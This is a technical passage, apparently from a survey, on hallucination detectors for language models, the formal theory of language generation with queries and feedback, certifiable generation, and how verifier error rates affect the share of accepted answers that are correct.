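The training data contained no prompts from HealthBench or MATH, so labels on other subjects helped on those benchmarks too. The MATH result is more surprising, because the probes had learned to find invented details, not faulty reasoning. Probes trained on labels did not always outperform plain entropy. On the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, entropy scored 0.94 on TriviaQA and the linear probe 0.92, although the adapted probe reached 0.97.

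A detector with a high AUC can still make many errors in use. With a threshold that wrongly flags 10 per cent of true details, the adapted probe found 72 per cent of the false ones on LongFact. In a text with 80 true details and 20 false ones, it would flag about 14 false details and 8 true ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for high-stakes use.

The labels also contained many errors. Obeso and colleagues inserted 904 errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages, and their labelling method found 729 of them. It also flagged 15.8 per cent of the unchanged details. The algorithm behind Theorem 2.3 would not work with such labels, because a single wrong one can make it reject a model permanently. If each true detail had an independent 15.8 per cent chance of a wrong label, the algorithm would reject a perfect model about 97 per cent of the time after only 20 true details.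 A probe can tolerate some random errors because it fits a pattern to thousands of labels. But the same method labelled the long-form test data, so a probe that learned the method's systematic errors would have scored higher on that test.

### Whether the labels transfer

The results on medical answers suggest that labels generalise well to new subjects, but other experiments show much poorer transfer. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined detectors on RAGTruth, a dataset of answers that are supposed to follow a supplied document or table, with human labels marking those that do not. One detector, a logistic regression on the hidden states of Llama-2 7B, had an AUC of 0.80 when trained and tested on RAGTruth, but the same detector scored 0.51 on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset.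 An established supervised probe called SAPLMA fell from 0.75 to 0.55.

Part of the original success came from a shortcut. RAGTruth contains three tasks, and Llama-2 7B hallucinated in 86 per cent of its answers when turning structured data into text, compared with 52 per cent when answering questions and 46 per cent when summarising. Dubanowska and colleagues wrote a rule that labels every data-to-text answer as a hallucination and every other answer as correct. Its AUC was 0.71, slightly above the 0.70 published for SAPLMA, though it doesn't use the content of the answers. A detector can learn this rule even from correct labels, and the rule fails when the mix of tasks changes.

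Datasets can contain other shortcuts. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detectors on six datasets and found that four of the datasets place the correct answer in the prompt. On one of these four, a program that only compares the wording of answers reached an AUC of 0.98. On HaluBench, where the model answers freely, two supervised probes scored about 0.91 with Llama-3.3-70B, while SelfCheckGPT, a label-free method that compares repeated answers, scored 0.54. The wording program still reached 0.77 there, so part of the probes' lead may come from wording.

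On RAGTruth, the same two probes did no better than chance, scoring about 0.47. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that RAGTruth remains unsolved for detectors that use hidden states, but the evidence is weak. They write that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on this dataset, but their table includes scores of 0.39 and 0.78. *Grounding Probes* (2026) later reported an average AUC of 0.90 across the six models whose answers make up RAGTruth, using probes on the hidden states of a separate model that reads each answer. These probes were trained on other answers from the same six models, so the result does not show that they would transfer to another dataset.

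The difference in transfer may depend on what changes between training and testing. HealthBench introduces a new subject, but the answers are still long and the errors are still invented details. RAGTruth and SQuAD differ in more than subject. Obeso and colleagues also found that probes trained only on short trivia answers, however many, scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones.

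Adding more labels of the same kind does not reliably improve a detector on unfamiliar data. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) increased the training set from 1,800 examples to two and four times that size. Accuracy improved slightly on familiar data and less consistently on unfamiliar data. Label-free scores avoid overfitting to one dataset, and a survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), describes them as generally more robust to changes in the data. But *A Robust Evaluation* also found that they perform close to chance on long answers.

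Greater variety in the labels seems to help more. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained linear probes on several kinds of true and false statement, again with Llama-3.3-70B. Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind. Probes for five of the kinds transferred well to one another, but a probe trained on lies told when the model was expected to lie had an AUC of only 0.28 on those five, so it tended to rank true statements as more suspect than false ones. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each. The hidden states therefore contained a signal that worked across all the kinds, but the narrower training sets were not enough to find it.

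## Asking whether a statement is true, and being told of mistakes

A detector checks a finished model, but a learner can also use outside feedback while it is generating. It may ask whether a string is valid before it outputs anything, or be told afterwards that an output was invalid. For some collections of languages, asking first lets a learner avoid every mistake, whereas a learner that is only told of its mistakes keeps making them indefinitely.

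### Questions about the target and questions about a candidate

Charikar and Pabbaraju add one membership query to each step of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's game. The adversary shows a string from the target language K. The learner then picks any string and asks whether it belongs to K, and the adversary has to answer truthfully. Finally, the learner outputs a string, which should be valid and new.

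Papers also use "membership query" for questions about a candidate, such as whether 12 belongs to L₅. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm uses only queries of this kind. The answers don't depend on which candidate is K, so they contain no information about the target. On the missing-number list, for example, 7 does not belong to N∖{7}, whether or not 7 is valid.

Questions about candidates only give a program access to a list that it could not store in full, and sometimes they are too weak even for that. Charikar and Pabbaraju prove that for every countable list, some learner stops making mistakes after a number of examples that depends on K but not on their order. A program that can only ask about candidates cannot guarantee this for every list, even if the lists are limited to two languages each. From here on, "query" means a question about K.

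### A deadline that holds for every target

A learner can generate in the limit from any countable list of languages without queries, but queries can still help it reach valid output within a fixed number of examples. A list allows uniform generation if there is a number t* such that every output is valid after t* distinct examples, whichever language is K and whatever order the examples come in. Finite lists allow this without queries, but the missing-number list does not.

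With one query per step, the missing-number list becomes easy, and the learner never makes a mistake. The learner asks about a number that has not appeared. If the number is valid, the learner outputs it. If not, that number is the missing one, and the learner can output any other.

Charikar and Pabbaraju give an example in which the learner needs only one query. The positive integers are split into blocks of increasing size, and each language consists of one block plus either all the negative even integers or all the negative odd ones. If the adversary begins by showing a whole block of a million numbers, the learner has no positive numbers left to output and still can't tell which negative numbers are valid. It can find out by asking whether −2 is valid.

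To characterise the collections that allow uniform generation with queries, Charikar and Pabbaraju define the generation-feedback dimension, or GF dimension. Let C_r be the set of languages that agree with all the examples and answers up to step r, and let S_r be the set of examples shown so far. The strings that are certain to be valid and new are

$$E_r=\Big(\bigcap_{L\in C_r}L\Big)\setminus S_r .$$

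The GF dimension is the largest d such that, for every learner strategy, some adversary can reach a step that has at least d distinct examples and an empty E_r. If there is no largest d, the dimension is infinite. A collection allows uniform generation with queries if and only if its GF dimension is finite.

If E_r is empty, then for any new string the learner might output, some language in C_r lacks that string, and the adversary can still make that language the target. If the dimension is infinite, the adversary can do this after any number of examples, so no deadline is possible. If the dimension is a finite d, the learner has a strategy that always leaves at least one safe string to output after d + 1 distinct examples.

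Charikar and Pabbaraju show that the dimension is infinite if the valid strings are all the integers except one or two. The adversary answers "yes" to each query and then shows the queried number as its next example, so the learner cannot save it for later. The adversary can do this for as long as it likes before answering "no". A second number may also be missing, and it could be any number that has not appeared, so the learner has to guess.

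But this guess is the only mistake the learner has to make. At later steps it can ask about a new number and output it if the answer is "yes". A second "no" would reveal the other missing number. Uniform generation therefore measures how late the last mistake can come, which may be a poor guide to how many mistakes the learner makes.

### Limited and unlimited queries

A limited number of queries does not help a learner that has no deadline. Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2026) prove in *Language Generation in the Limit: Noise, Loss, and Feedback* that if a learner can generate from a collection in the limit with a fixed maximum number of queries, then a learner without queries can too, even if the collection is uncountable.

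The block example shows why. A learner without queries can assume that −2 is invalid, output negative odd numbers, and switch to even ones if −2 ever appears. If −2 is valid, it must eventually appear. The switch may come later than any fixed deadline, which generation in the limit allows.

The general proof works the same way. The new learner runs a copy of the old one and answers its questions itself, with "yes" if the string has appeared among the examples and "no" otherwise. When a new example turns a "no" into a "yes", the learner reruns the copy from the beginning with the corrected answer. The copy may ask different questions after receiving that answer.

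The answers can change only finitely many times. As long as the earlier answers stay the same, an answer can change only from "no" to "yes", so the sequence of answers moves in one direction through a binary tree of depth i. With three queries, the tree has 15 nodes and the answers can change at most 14 times. After the last change, all the answers are correct, because any valid string that had received a "no" would eventually appear and cause another change.

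A learner that can make one query at every step, forever, can generate from some collections that no learner can generate from without queries. In one example, from another theorem by Bai and colleagues, the target K contains either every negative integer or every integer from some point upward, and it may contain any other integers as well. Because those other integers are arbitrary, there are uncountably many possible targets.

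A learner with queries outputs −1, −2, −3 and so on, asking whether each number is in K. If the answer is ever "no", K lacks a negative integer and must therefore contain every integer from some point upward. The learner then switches to 1, 2, 3 and so on, and makes no more mistakes once it reaches that point.

Without queries, an adversary can defeat any learner. It shows 1, 2, 3 and so on until the learner outputs a positive number that has not appeared. The learner must eventually do this, because K may consist of the positive integers alone. The adversary then never shows that number. It shows −1 and continues with larger positive numbers until the learner outputs another one that has not appeared. It leaves that one out too, shows −2, and repeats. In the end it has shown every negative integer, so the strings it has shown form a possible target, and the learner has output infinitely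 many numbers outside it.

Each half of this collection is easy on its own. If K is known to contain every negative integer, the learner can output those, and if K is known to contain every integer from some point upward, it can count up from 1. Bai and colleagues prove that a learner with unlimited queries can generate from the union of any countable number of collections that each allow uniform generation. The learner takes the collections in turn and assumes that K belongs to the current one. After enough examples, the languages in that collection that still fit have infinitely many strings in common. The learner outputs these strings, queries each one, and moves to the next collection if the answer is "no".

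### Countable inner covers

*Language Generation with Feedback* (Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for learners that output an infinite set of strings at each step instead of a single string. From some step onward, every set must lie inside K. A learner with queries can do this if and only if the collection has a countable inner cover, which is a list of infinite sets C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on such that every possible target contains at least one of them. These sets do not have to be possible targets themselves.

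A countable collection is its own inner cover. The uncountable collection above also has one, consisting of the set of negative integers and, for each integer i ≥ 0, the set of integers from i upward.

*Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (Mansouri, Pour and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that a cover is enough. The learner asks about every possible string in a fixed order, one per step. At each step it outputs the first set in the cover that contains no string that has received the answer "no". Let C_k be the first set in the cover that lies inside K. The learner never rules out C_k, but each earlier set contains an invalid string that the learner eventually asks about. After finitely many steps, the learner therefore outputs C_k at every step.

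Suppose K consists of −1, −2 and every integer from 5 upward, and the learner asks about 0, −1, 1, −2, 2, −3, 3 and so on. For the first five steps it outputs the set of negative integers. At the sixth step it learns that −3 is invalid. It has already ruled out the sets that begin at 0, 1 and 2, so it outputs the integers from 3 upward. It learns that 3 is invalid at the seventh step and that 4 is invalid at the ninth. From then on it outputs the integers from 5 upward.

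A cover is also necessary, because the learner's output depends only on the examples and answers so far. There are only countably many finite sequences of examples and answers, so the learner can output only countably many sets. Every possible target must contain at least one of these sets, so they form an inner cover.

The condition is equivalent to the one Bai and colleagues proved sufficient. If a collection has a countable inner cover, the targets that contain C₁ form one group, those that contain C₂ another, and so on. Each group allows uniform generation, since the learner can output strings from the set its targets share. Conversely, if a collection is a countable union of parts that each allow uniform generation, the infinite sets of shared strings that their algorithm uses form a countable inner cover.

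A learner that outputs one string at a time can sometimes succeed without a countable inner cover. Suppose the strings are statements paired with their negations, and the possible targets are all the sets that contain exactly one statement from each pair, the true one. At each step the learner picks a pair from which nothing has appeared and asks whether one of its statements is true. It outputs that statement if it is true and the negation if it is not, so it never makes a mistake. But this collection of targets has no countable inner cover. Given any countable list of infinite sets, one can take a statement from each set, always from a new pair, and choose a target in which all of these statements are false, so that the target contains none of the sets.

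Every countable collection has a cover and needs no queries for plain generation, so queries are useful there only for harder goals, such as uniform generation and identification. Bai and colleagues prove that a learner with queries can identify K in every countable collection. The learner asks about each string in a fixed order and applies Gold's rule to the answers, so the adversary cannot delay it through the order of the text. Once it has identified K, the learner can also generate with full breadth, as can a learner that receives a label for every string.

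### Being told of mistakes

*Language Generation with Feedback* also studies a second kind of feedback, in which the learner finds out whether each output was valid only after producing it, and cannot ask questions.

Queries are at least as powerful as mistake reports, because a learner can always query the string it is about to output. Bai and colleagues' algorithm for combining collections queries only its own outputs, so it would work equally well with mistake reports.

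The main result of *Language Generation with Feedback* is that a learner who receives mistake reports can generate in the limit from a collection if and only if the collection has a countable inner cover. This holds even though the learner now outputs single strings, and the proof consists of two short arguments.

A cover is enough because the learner can output new strings from C₁ until it is told of a mistake, then new strings from C₂ until the next mistake, and so on. If C_k is the first set in the cover that lies inside K, the learner never moves past C_k, so it makes at most k − 1 mistakes.

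A countable inner cover is necessary for a learner to succeed. For any successful learner and any target K, there is a finite history of examples and reports after which no further examples from K can lead the learner into a mistake. Otherwise an adversary could keep causing mistakes while still showing all of K. If the learner then receives its own outputs as examples, with each one reported as valid, it produces an infinite set of new strings inside K. This set depends only on the finite history. There are countably many such histories, so these sets form a countable inner cover.

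Mistake reports are not enough for the pairs of statements. Whenever the learner outputs a statement from an undecided pair, the adversary can declare it false and show its negation as an example. The adversary can show true statements from the other pairs in between, and the learner still makes infinitely many mistakes.

The table gives the number of mistakes the best learner makes in the worst case. "No common limit" means that the learner always stops making mistakes eventually, but no single limit on the number of mistakes holds for all targets.

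| Possible targets | Examples only | Told of mistakes | One query per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, or N without one number | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| N without any finite set of numbers | finite, no common limit | finite, no common limit | finite, no common limit |
| Every negative integer, or every integer from some point upward, plus any others | infinite | finite, no common limit | finite, no common limit |
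| One statement from each pair of opposites | infinite | infinite | 0 |

On the first list, a learner with only examples can make at most one mistake by never outputting the same number twice. In the second row, even queries give no common limit on mistakes, since the first thousand numbers the learner asks about and the first thousand it outputs may all be invalid.

### Errors in the examples and in the feedback

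Without feedback, a small flaw in the examples can make generation impossible. Bai and colleagues construct a collection from which a learner can generate in the limit when the examples are complete and correct. The task becomes impossible if the adversary may include one invalid string, and also if it may instead leave out one valid string.

*Language Generation with Feedback* shows that generation with feedback remains possible even if the adversary corrupts the examples arbitrarily. The learner that works through an inner cover still succeeds because it uses the examples only to avoid repeating them, and they don't need to be valid for that.

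The feedback may also contain errors, as long as there are only finitely many. The simple learner would fail, because one false report of a mistake could make it abandon the right set forever, just as one wrong label can make Gold's rule reject K forever. To fix this, the learner returns to each set infinitely often, using the order C₁, C₁, C₂, C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on, and never outputs the same string twice. After the last false report, it changes sets only when it has made a mistake. It then either settles on a set that causes no more mistakes or comes back to one that lies inside K.

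The restriction to finitely many errors is severe. A fact-checker who is wrong 1 per cent of the time would give infinitely many false reports in an endless game, and this learner would never settle. The tolerance for bad examples also assumes that the learner can search for as long as it needs. If the first suitable set is the millionth in the cover, the learner may make 999,999 mistakes before reaching it.

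### The number of mistakes without any reports

Several papers from 2026 count the mistakes of a learner that sees only examples. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold, 2026) begins with two languages that share only finitely many strings. Suppose they share a million strings and the adversary shows all of these first. A learner that outputs only shared strings makes no mistakes until they run out. It then has to choose between the languages and may choose the wrong one, so it makes at most one mistake, but that mistake can come more than a million steps into the game.

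For a list of N languages, they prove that a learner can limit its mistakes to log₂N, rounded down. The learner uses the weighting rule that Joshi and colleagues devised for answering questions, replacing rules for correct answers with candidate languages and demonstrated answers with new examples. In both settings, the learner is never told about its mistakes. This learner also makes its last mistake as early as any learner can guarantee for the list.

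Some lists of N languages force every learner to make this many mistakes. Take eight languages, each named by three binary digits. Each language contains every prefix of its name and infinitely many strings that belong to no other language. For example, language 010 contains "0", "01" and "010". If the learner's first output belongs only to languages whose names begin with 0, the adversary shows "1", and if it belongs only to languages whose names begin with 1, the adversary shows "0". The adversary does the same with the second and third digits, so the learner makes three mistakes.

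Mistake reports would not help on this list, because each new example already shows that the last output was invalid. One query per step would prevent all three mistakes. The learner would ask whether "0" is valid, then output "0" if it is and "1" if it is not. It would choose each later digit the same way, making a query before each output.

Kleinberg and colleagues adapt the weighting rule to infinite lists by giving the i-th candidate a starting weight of 1/i² and considering the first 2ᵗ candidates at step t. If K is the i-th language on the list, the learner makes at most

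$$3\log_2 i+\log_2(\pi^2/6)$$

mistakes. This is 30 for the thousandth language and 60 for the millionth. One of the three logarithms covers the steps before the learner starts to consider K, and the other two come from K's low starting weight.

On infinite lists, a learner may have to choose between making few mistakes and making its last mistake early. A modified version of Charikar and Pabbaraju's algorithm, which gives priority to candidates early on the list, guarantees a time for the last mistake that depends only on K and the candidates before it. But if K is ith on the list, the guarantee allows up to 2(i − 1) mistakes, or 1,998 for the thousandth language. Kleinberg and colleagues construct a list on which any learner with a comparable time guarantee must make mistakes in proportion to i. At certain steps, the learner must choose between a string that belongs only to an early candidate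 and one that belongs to all the later ones. If it always favours the early candidate, it makes a mistake at each of these steps when K is further down the list. Otherwise, its last mistake may come later than the guaranteed time when K is the early candidate.

In *No-Regret Language Generation*, Li, Raman and Tewari (2026) let the learner make mistakes forever, as long as the mistakes become rare. Their learner is not told about its mistakes either. They call a collection no-regret generatable if a single learner can keep the number of mistakes in the first T steps growing more slowly than T, whichever language is K and whatever examples the adversary shows.

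In one example, the strings come in blocks of size 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each block contains at most one invalid string. A learner cannot generate from this collection in the limit, because it eventually uses up any block, and each new one may lead to another mistake. But if it never repeats a string and each block it moves to is untouched and at least twice as large as the last, its mistakes over T steps grow only logarithmically in T. Telling the learner about its mistakes would not be enough to stop them, because the collection has no countable inner cover. If it could ask whether one string is valid at each step, it would make no mistakes. It could ask about a string in an untouched block and, if that string was invalid, output another from the same block.

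Conversely, the collection of all targets with finitely many invalid strings is countable and the mistakes always end. But it is not no-regret generatable, because for any T, there is a target for which all of the learner's first T outputs are invalid.

Li and colleagues report that a study of hallucination rates by Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang takes a related approach. The study also permits infinitely many invalid outputs and measures their long-run frequency, but it does so separately for each target and each order of examples. By this standard, a learner can reduce its hallucination rate to zero on the collection just described, although nothing limits how long it may produce only invalid strings. Li and colleagues discuss this standard for the usual game, in which the learner sees only examples.

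Li and colleagues also connect generation with prediction. In a prediction game, an adversary names one string after another, and a predictor says whether each is valid and then hears the right answer. The Littlestone dimension d is the number of mistakes that even the best predictor can be forced to make. It is 1 for the missing-number list, since a predictor can answer "valid" until it is wrong once. If d is finite, a generator that never receives such answers can still keep its mistakes in T steps to the order of

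$$d\,\log_2(1+T/d).$$

With d = 10 and a million steps, this is about 166 mistakes, ignoring constants. For some collections, this many mistakes are unavoidable, up to a constant factor. A finite VC dimension is not enough for no-regret generation.

This bound assumes that all the examples are valid. Li and colleagues also study examples that may not fit any candidate. For each candidate, the number of the learner's outputs outside it exceeds the number of examples outside it by at most the order of √(dT log₂(1 + T/d)), or about 12,900 for the same values of d and T. If 2 per cent of the examples were invalid, about 3.3 per cent of the outputs could be invalid.

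## Knowing when the output can be trusted

A learner that generates in the limit eventually stops producing invalid strings, but it cannot detect when this has happened. Queries alone do not solve this. In the earlier example where K consists of −1, −2 and every integer from 5 upward, the learner settles on the integers from 5 upward at the ninth step, but it cannot then rule out that a later query will return "no" and force another change.

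Mansouri and colleagues compare this with how engineers usually track a model's performance during training to decide when it is ready for use. They ask under what conditions a learner in the formal model could have a similar signal.

### Stable and certifiable generation

In their setting the learner outputs an infinite set of strings at each step, much as a trained model can go on producing new text. Generation is stable if, from some step onward, the output set lies inside K and never changes. Generation is certifiable if the learner can also announce that its output is valid, under two conditions:

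- Whenever the learner makes the announcement, its output set lies inside every candidate that fits the evidence so far.
- The learner makes the announcement after finitely many steps, whichever candidate is K and whatever order the examples come in.

After the announcement, the learner can keep the same output forever, because further evidence can only remove candidates. Every certifiable collection therefore allows stable generation.

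The converse is false. On the missing-number list without N, a learner that always guesses that the missing number is the smallest one not yet shown eventually settles on K, so it generates stably. But if K is N∖{7}, the learner can never rule out that 7 is valid and just hasn't been shown yet.

### Certifying from examples alone

Theorem 3.5 of the paper gives the exact condition for certification without queries. Each candidate K must contain a finite set T_K, called a witness, such that

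$$\Big|\bigcap_{L\in\mathcal L:\;T_K\subseteq L} L\,\Big|=\infty ,$$

where 𝓛 is the collection of candidates. In words, all the candidates that contain the witness must have infinitely many strings in common.

If a learner certifies its output at some step, the examples so far form such a witness, because the infinite output set lies inside every candidate that contains them. Conversely, if every candidate has a witness, the learner can look at each step for the strings that all the remaining candidates share, and certify them once there are infinitely many. This happens at the latest when the whole of T_K has appeared. (The theorem ignores how hard these shared strings may be to compute.)

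If the i-th candidate on the list is the set of multiples of i, one example is enough for the learner to certify some outputs. A learner that sees 12 can certify every multiple of 12, because every candidate that contains 12 also contains all multiples of 12. It still does not know what K is. If K is the set of even numbers, no number of examples will identify it, because they all fit the set of all numbers too.

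An older line of research concerns certainty about K itself. Mukouchi (1994), in *Inductive Inference of Recursive Concepts*, studied finite identification, in which the learner makes a single guess that must be right. With positive examples, this requires each candidate to have a finite subset that no other candidate contains. Certifiable generation requires less, since other candidates may contain the subset as long as all the candidates containing it share infinitely many strings.

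Pattern languages are a more natural example. The language of a pattern such as xyyx contains every string formed by replacing each variable with a string of letters, possibly empty, and using the same replacement wherever that variable recurs. Setting x = a and y = b gives abba. Doubling every letter gives aabbbbaa, which is also in the language because x = aa and y = bb produce it. For any pattern made up only of variables, repeating every letter of a string in the language k times gives another string in the language. After one nonempty example, the learner can therefore certify all such repetitions of it without knowing the pattern, though these strings may be a tiny part of K. Yet when the alphabet has two letters, no learner can identify these languages even in the limit.

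Certification can also come late. Mansouri and colleagues construct a collection whose i-th language consists of the even numbers from 2 to 2i and an infinite set of odd numbers that belong to no other language. Once the learner sees an odd example, it can identify K and certify its output. But if K is the millionth language, an adversary can show a million even numbers first. The learner can tell when its output becomes safe, but no deadline for this holds for every target.

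On the missing-number list without N, a learner can never certify a number it hasn't seen. Suppose it has seen a finite set T of examples. The candidates that contain T are the sets N∖{i} for every i outside T. Each number outside T is missing from one of these candidates, so the only numbers they all share are those in T.

### What a negative answer adds

If the learner can ask one validity query per step, as in the model of Charikar and Pabbaraju, then a witness has two parts, a finite set P_K of strings inside K and a finite set N_K of strings outside it. According to Theorem 4.6, certification with queries is possible if and only if every candidate K has such a pair for which infinitely many strings belong to every candidate that contains all of P_K and none of N_K. The learner can ask about every possible string in a fixed order, so it eventually gets an answer for each string in P_K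 and N_K.

For N∖{i}, the pair can consist of an empty P_K and the single negative string i. Suppose K is N∖{7} and the learner asks about 1, 2, 3 and so on. After six "yes" answers, the learner can certify only 1 through 6. The seventh answer, "no", rules out every candidate except N∖{7}, just as the label "7 is invalid" would, so the learner can then certify the whole set at once.

Negative answers help finite identification in the same way. On the list of multiples, the answers "2 is valid" and "1 is invalid" leave only the even numbers. *Finite identification with positive and with complete data* (de Jongh and Vargas, 2018) shows that, for finite collections, negative examples make a difference only if one candidate contains another. For infinite collections, they can make a difference even when no candidate contains another. For example, no set N∖{i} contains another, but positive examples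 never determine which of them is K.

### When nothing may be wrong

If N is put back on the list, so that perhaps no number is missing, the collection is not certifiable even with queries. Theorem 4.6 requires a witness for every candidate. The sets N∖{i} still have one, because the negative string i rules out N as well. But any witness for N would have an empty negative part, since no string lies outside N. Its positive part would be some finite set P, which fits N and also N∖{i} for every i outside P. These candidates share only the numbers in P, so N has no witness.

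If a number is missing, the learner will find it and can then certify everything else. If none is missing, the learner will keep asking forever, because even a million "yes" answers let it certify only the numbers it has asked about or seen.

Adding N also makes stable generation impossible for a learner without queries, as Kalavasis and colleagues proved. They left open exactly which collections allow it, and Theorem 3.4 of Mansouri and colleagues answers this question. Stable generation without queries is possible if and only if one can give every candidate L a finite witness T_L ⊆ L such that

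1. all the candidates with the same witness share infinitely many strings, and
2. if L contains the witness of L′ and L′ contains the witness of L, the two witnesses are the same.

The learner picks any candidate that fits the examples and whose witness has appeared. It then outputs the strings that all candidates with that witness share. Once the witness of K has appeared, the second condition ensures that any candidate the learner can pick has the same witness as K. From then on, the output is valid and cannot change.

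The numbers below i can serve as the witness for N∖{i} as long as N is not on the list. Once N is added, no choice of witnesses works. Let T be the witness of N. N contains every witness, and N∖{i} contains T whenever i is outside T, so the second condition requires every such N∖{i} to have T as its witness too. But the only numbers these sets all share are those in T, which violates the first condition.

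Queries make stable generation possible again, since the learner can keep N as its output until a "no" reveals the missing number. More generally, if a learner with queries can generate from a collection by outputting sets, it can also do so stably, because the learner that works through a countable inner cover eventually settles on one set. Certification may still be impossible, as the list with N shows.

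### Identifiable but impossible to certify

No learner can identify K on this list from examples, but Mansouri and colleagues show that identifiability would not be enough to prevent this failure. Their counterexample resembles an endless encyclopedia with original entries a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, and a rival version of each, m₁, m₂, m₃ and so on. Either all the originals are valid and all the rivals are invalid, or this holds for every entry except one, entry j, whose original is invalid and whose rival is valid.

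Identification is easy, even without feedback. The learner guesses that all the originals are valid until a rival m_j appears among the examples. If m_j is valid, it must eventually appear, and the learner then permanently changes its guess. It can also certify the new guess, because only one candidate contains m_j.

But if all the originals are valid, no finite set of answers can certify this. Either answer, "a₅ is valid" or "m₅ is invalid", rules out entry 5 as the exception but gives no information about the other entries. After finitely many examples and answers, infinitely many entries remain unsettled, and any of them could be the exception. The remaining candidates share only the originals the learner has already settled.

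A learner cannot certify the true candidate in this collection because that candidate differs from each of its competitors in a different place, and finite evidence can rule out only finitely many of them. A learner that identifies K in the limit can assume that there is no exception and correct itself if one turns up, but a certificate does not allow for later corrections.

Conversely, any collection that a learner can certify with queries allows stable generation without them. Only countably many pairs of finite sets could serve as witnesses in Theorem 4.6, so a learner without queries can list them. It uses the first pair for which all the positive strings have appeared among the examples and none of the negative strings have. Any unsuitable pair listed before the right one either never qualifies or is ruled out when one of its negative strings appears, so the output eventually stops changing.

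| Possible targets | Stable, examples only | Certifiable, examples only | Stable with queries | Certifiable with queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers up to 2i, plus odd numbers found in no other language | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| N without one number | yes | no | yes | yes |
| All original entries, or all but one and its rival | yes | no | yes | no |
| N, or N without one number | no | no | yes | no |

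### Teaching sets

A teaching set for K is a finite set of its strings whose appearance guarantees success, whatever other examples appear. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Characterizing Language Generation in the Limit* that one well-chosen string per candidate is enough for plain generation from a countable collection, although an adversary may delay that string for as long as it likes. Stable and certifiable generation may need larger sets. For any n, Mansouri and colleagues give a countable collection for which both need n strings. Each candidate contains all of an infinite set A and fewer than n strings from another infinite set B, or all of B and fewer than n strings from A, or all of both. Once n strings from A have appeared, the learner can certify A, but any smaller set of examples fits candidates of each of the first two types, and those candidates may have no other strings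 in common.

### What a claim of enough checking depends on

Checks on some of a model's outputs can prove that all the others are valid. In this formal setting, they do so only if every candidate set of valid outputs that fits the results contains all the others. This depends on which errors are possible as well as on the number of checks. For example, if the outputs are numbers and only the first 100 could be invalid, the later ones need no checks. But if any number could be invalid, passing earlier checks doesn't prove that the next number is valid.

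The theorems concern a very strict claim, that an infinite set of outputs contains no errors. Favourable checks are still useful. Random checks can support a claim about the error rate, and a system that releases only outputs it has checked does not need to certify the rest.

A certificate can also be wrong if the target is not on the learner's list of candidates. Suppose 7 and 12 are both invalid, but the learner assumes that exactly one number is invalid. It asks about 1, 2, 3 and so on, gets its first "no" at 7, and certifies N∖{7}, which wrongly includes 12. Five more queries would have shown that no candidate was right. Mukouchi studied learners that must either identify the target or report after finitely many steps that no candidate fits. He found that this is possible for very few collections when learners see only positive examples, but possible for some rich ones when they see labelled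 examples.

A single wrong answer from the oracle can also lead the learner to certify an invalid output. For example, if 7 is the only invalid number but the oracle mistakenly rejects 3, the learner certifies N∖{3}, which contains 7. Mansouri and colleagues leave open what a learner could certify from noisy or deliberately corrupted data.

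## Verifiers that make errors, and models that check themselves

In the last example, one false "no" made the learner certify the wrong set. Real verifiers often make errors too. Software tests miss bugs, and a language model that grades answers may accept one that is fluent but wrong. Approval from such a verifier can make an output more likely to be correct but can't guarantee it, and how much more likely depends on the generator as well as the verifier.

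### What approval is worth

Suppose a generator answers a question correctly with probability p, and the verifier accepts a correct answer with probability a and a wrong one with probability b. On a single draw, the chance of an accepted correct answer is pa, and the chance of an accepted wrong answer is (1 − p)b. The share of accepted answers that are correct is therefore

$$\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}.$$

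With a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the share of accepted answers that are correct is 69 per cent if p is 0.2, but only 16 per cent if p is 0.02. The verifier is equally accurate in both cases, but at p = 0.02 the generator produces 49 wrong answers for every correct one, so accepted wrong answers outnumber accepted correct ones by more than five to one.

Approval multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by a/b, which is 9 here. This makes false acceptances much more harmful than false rejections. At p = 0.02, accepting every correct answer would raise the share of accepted answers that are correct only from 16 to 17 per cent, while lowering b to 0.01 instead would raise it to 65 per cent. If b is zero, every accepted answer is correct, and false rejections only mean that more answers must be drawn. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*,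 give proof checkers as an example of verifiers with no false acceptances.

Language models that act as verifiers are far from this standard. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which brings together research on verifier errors, reports that one such model accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 per cent of correct ones on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. If a generator is right 20 per cent of the time, only 38 per cent of the answers accepted at those rates would be correct. AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematical solutions, rejected 39.2 per cent of correct answers but accepted only 2.0 per cent of wrong ones. With the same generator, 88 per cent of the answers it accepted would be correct, but each acceptance would take about seven draws instead of about two. The comparison probably favours AceMath, because researchers made the wrong answers in its test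 by corrupting correct ones, which may have made them easier to spot.

The rate b also depends on which wrong answers the verifier sees. According to *Checking the Checkers*, answers that were just a single symbol or a generic opening phrase raised Llama-3-70B's average false-positive rate to 80.6 per cent.

### Drawing more samples

One way to use a verifier is to draw answers until it accepts one. Suppose each answer is correct with probability p, and the verifier accepts a correct answer with probability a and an incorrect one with probability b. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, prove that this method takes 1/(pa + (1 − p)b) draws on average. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, that is about 4 draws at p = 0.2 and 9 at p = 0.02. Because the draws are independent, an answer accepted on the hundredth draw is no more likely to be correct than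 one accepted on the first.

A larger budget makes the verifier more likely to accept something. The table shows the results at p = 0.02 if the search stops after a fixed number of draws. The last column is for a verifier that also accepts 90 per cent of correct answers but never accepts a wrong one.

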